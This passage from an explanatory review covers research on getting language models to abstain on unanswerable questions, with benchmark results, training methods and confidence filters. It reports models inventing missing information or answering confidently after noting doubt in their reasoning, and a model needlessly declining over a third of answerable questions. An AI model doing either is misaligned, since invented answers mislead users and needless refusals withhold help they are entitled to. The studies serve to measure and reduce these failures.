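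The supervised stage mattered most for the explanations. Without it, the model still learned to say "I don't know", probably because it already did so in some replies. But it rarely explained correctly what was missing, so the larger reward was hard to discover.

Removing the penalty for needless abstention also had a large effect. The model then declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions, but also 36.2% of the answerable ones.

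### Does reasoning training reduce abstention?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention more broadly, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, don't make clear what the user wants or leave out necessary facts. For example, one question gives the dose per kilogram of a drug prescribed for a dog and asks how much to give her, but doesn't state her weight.

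Kirichenko and colleagues, who presented the benchmark at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Tülu 3. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B abstained correctly most often on average. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did barely better than the version with 8 billion.

In the best-known result, reasoning training lowered correct abstention by an average of 24% across only two models, s1.1 32B and DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, each compared with the chat model its developers started from. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer generally made their answers more accurate but reduced abstention further.

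Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

The 24% figure is not a reliable estimate for 2026 models in general, because all the models in the study date from early 2025 or before and developers have since changed how they train reasoning models. Ravikumar (2026) writes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that training for honesty has narrowed the gap in deployed models, but does not measure by how much. Models released in 2026 also differ widely on BullshitBench, so a single figure would describe few of them well.

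In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported AbstentionBench results for small models. Their score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are justified. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 0.59. The team's own 4B model, trained only on mathematics, scored 0.47 when told to be slightly cautious and 0.68 when told to be very cautious. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to reduce abstention if its reward gives credit for abstaining.

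### Training on a single prompt

If reasoning models notice that information is missing but answer anyway, they may need very little training to abstain. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, tested this with one problem, which asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gives the per-minute price only for the time after the first 16 minutes.

They first checked the premise on 404 unanswerable questions. Qwen3-4B identified the problem in its written reasoning for 316 of them, then gave an unsupported answer to 135 of those (43%). *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concluded that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so.

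Li and Gu's method uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher" copy stays fixed and receives an instruction to answer if the information allows it and otherwise abstain. The "student" copy doesn't receive this instruction. The student writes replies to the payphone problem, and at every token the software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible next token. Training reduces the difference, measured as

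Σ s(v) log(s(v) / t(v))

where s(v) is the student's probability for token v and t(v) is the teacher's. Suppose the student gives "assume" a probability of 0.6 and "cannot" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The difference is 0.6 ln 3 + 0.4 ln 0.5, or about 0.38, and training makes "cannot" more likely.

This method needs no labels because the teacher supplies the target. It also avoids much of the exploration problem, since training can raise the probability of "cannot" even if the student never generated that word.

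After ten rounds of 32 replies, Li and Gu tested the student on 744 questions, without the instruction.

| Model | Right, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 84.7% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with instruction | 82.6% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on one problem | 83.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 90.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, with instruction | 90.3% | 74.8% |
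| Qwen3-4B, trained on one problem | 87.1% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 92.1% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, with instruction | 90.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on one problem | 89.1% | 85.9% |

The missing information caused the increase in abstention. Training on problems without mathematics, such as one asking which option someone had chosen under an unstated rule, also increased abstention. Training on the payphone problem with the missing price added did not.

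The two larger students abstained more than their teachers, so training did more than teach them to follow the instruction by default. Part of the change seems to be that they became more cautious in general. Qwen3-4B wrongly declined 3.2% of the answerable questions after training, compared with 0.6% when it was given the instruction.

The payphone problem was also unusually effective. Training on it gave 86.6% overall accuracy, although the disagreement between student and teacher on it was in the lowest tenth. Li and Gu also trained Qwen3-4B separately on six other unanswerable problems, which they chose by their level of disagreement. Accuracy was 82% to 84% for the four with high or medium disagreement, close to the 81.9% from the instruction alone, and 67% to 68% for the two with the least, about the same as without training. Training on a single problem can therefore often replace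 the instruction, but the evidence that it does better comes mostly from the payphone problem.

The test questions were also similar in kind. The unanswerable ones mostly lacked necessary information, including those from AbstentionBench, which were ordinary exam questions with the background removed. Li and Gu did not test invented names or obscure facts. They acknowledge that the method requires a model that already responds to the instruction, and that it won't fix factual errors the teacher doesn't detect. All their models came from one family and had at most 8 billion parameters.

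### Filtering answers by confidence

A confidence filter doesn't require retraining the model that answers. The software gets an answer and an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. It shows the answer if the estimate is high enough and otherwise shows "I don't know".

The confidence estimate can come from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or from asking the model in a follow-up prompt whether its answer is true and taking the probability of the token "True". Both methods take little compute, but the probabilities of the answer's tokens also depend on how predictable the wording is.

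Semantic entropy uses agreement between repeated answers instead. The software asks the question several times, groups answers with the same meaning, and computes

−Σ P(g) log₂ P(g)

where P(g) is the share of answers in group g. If eight of ten answers name Chile in various wordings and two name Peru, the semantic entropy is about 0.72 bits. If all ten name different countries, it is 3.3 bits. If all ten give the same wrong country it is 0, so this method misses errors that a model makes consistently.

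Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, compared such estimates for Gemma 3 4B on six datasets. They measured how often each method rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Averaged over the datasets, the figure was 66% for token probabilities, 63% for semantic entropy and 58% for the "True" prompt. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that many people answer wrongly, the figure for semantic entropy was only 44%, perhaps because a model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it every time.

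The researchers' own estimate reached 79%. It measures how strongly the second part of each layer, which they treat as the main store of facts, changes the residual stream as the model answers. They trained it on labelled answers from the same datasets, which gave it an advantage over the simpler estimates.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Xu and colleagues also describe conformal abstention, a way to choose the filter's threshold. It requires a calibration set of n questions with known answers. The software computes the uncertainty of the model's answer to each question and sorts these values from lowest to highest. To have the model answer a share s of future questions, the software sets the threshold to the value at position s × (n + 1), rounded up.

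With 999 calibration questions and a target of 60%, the threshold is the 600th lowest uncertainty. The chance that the model will answer a new question is then between 60% and 60.1%. The method also gives a lower bound on the chance that an answer is right. If the model got 500 of the 999 questions right, and 450 of those right answers pass the filter, the bound is

(450/501) × (500/999) / 0.601 ≈ 0.748

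This is just below the 75% accuracy among the 600 answers that passed. A developer can choose the coverage but can't set a selective risk of, say, 5%, because the risk depends on how well the uncertainty estimate separates right answers from wrong ones. Even with the researchers' own estimate, about a quarter of the answers that passed were wrong on average.

Both bounds assume that the new question and the calibration questions are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same source in random order. If developers calibrate the filter on trivia and a user types random characters, neither bound applies. The bounds also describe averages over many questions, not the chance that a particular answer is right. The bound on right answers is also approximate, because it uses the share of right answers in the calibration set as the model's true accuracy.

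### Reinforcement learning against a filter

Terven and colleagues compared the approaches directly, using Qwen3-14B and the reward described earlier (1 − τ, −τ or 0). They tested on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. All the questions had answers, so the comparison does not cover nonsense.

Their simple filter used the probability of "True", which they calibrated on 500 other TriviaQA questions. For the learned selector, they trained an additional set of weights to predict whether an answer was right, using 8,000 of the model's own answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. They also trained the answering model with four versions of reinforcement learning. They trained the selector and each version three times, with different random seeds.

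The table shows averages for τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85, neither of which the reinforcement learning had used. The score is the average reward per question, so a model that always abstains scores 0. For reinforcement learning, the table shows the version with the best score.

| Method | TriviaQA score | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | NQ-Open score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open selective risk |
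|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Simple filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector allowed more answers than the simple filter, and fewer of them were wrong. The score improved by between 0.016 and 0.020 for all three seeds. Much of the extra coverage came at τ = 0.85, where the simple filter allowed only 2 of the 2,000 answers. Giving the simple filter the same 8,000 labelled answers did not help, so the selector must have learned something that the probability of "True" did not capture.

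The results of reinforcement learning varied much more. For example, making the reward depend on the requested threshold raised the score with two seeds and lowered it with the third. In an earlier experiment with the same model, a reward that penalised errors did far better on TriviaQA than a right-or-wrong reward (by 0.167 points per question), but was not clearly better than the simple filter.

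Terven and colleagues leave open the possibility that reinforcement learning can teach abstention. They used only 504 questions for it, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand, and groups without any abstentions may have weakened the training. They used four times as many questions for the selector. Its three training runs took about 2 hours in total, compared with about 24 hours for the 12 reinforcement learning runs.

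On NQ-Open, the selector still ranked answers better than the simple filter, rating a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 65% for the filter, but its confidence was too high. At τ = 0.85, fewer than 15% of the answers it allows should be wrong. The actual figure was 11.3% on TriviaQA and 33.8% on NQ-Open. None of the methods scored above zero on NQ-Open, so always abstaining would have been better.

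The grading may have made the NQ-Open results look worse than they were. The software marked an answer right only if it matched one of the reference answers after minor tidying. A person working with ChatGPT checked 150 replies from both datasets and found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. Correcting these labels raised the selector's score on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004, with an uncertainty range that included zero.
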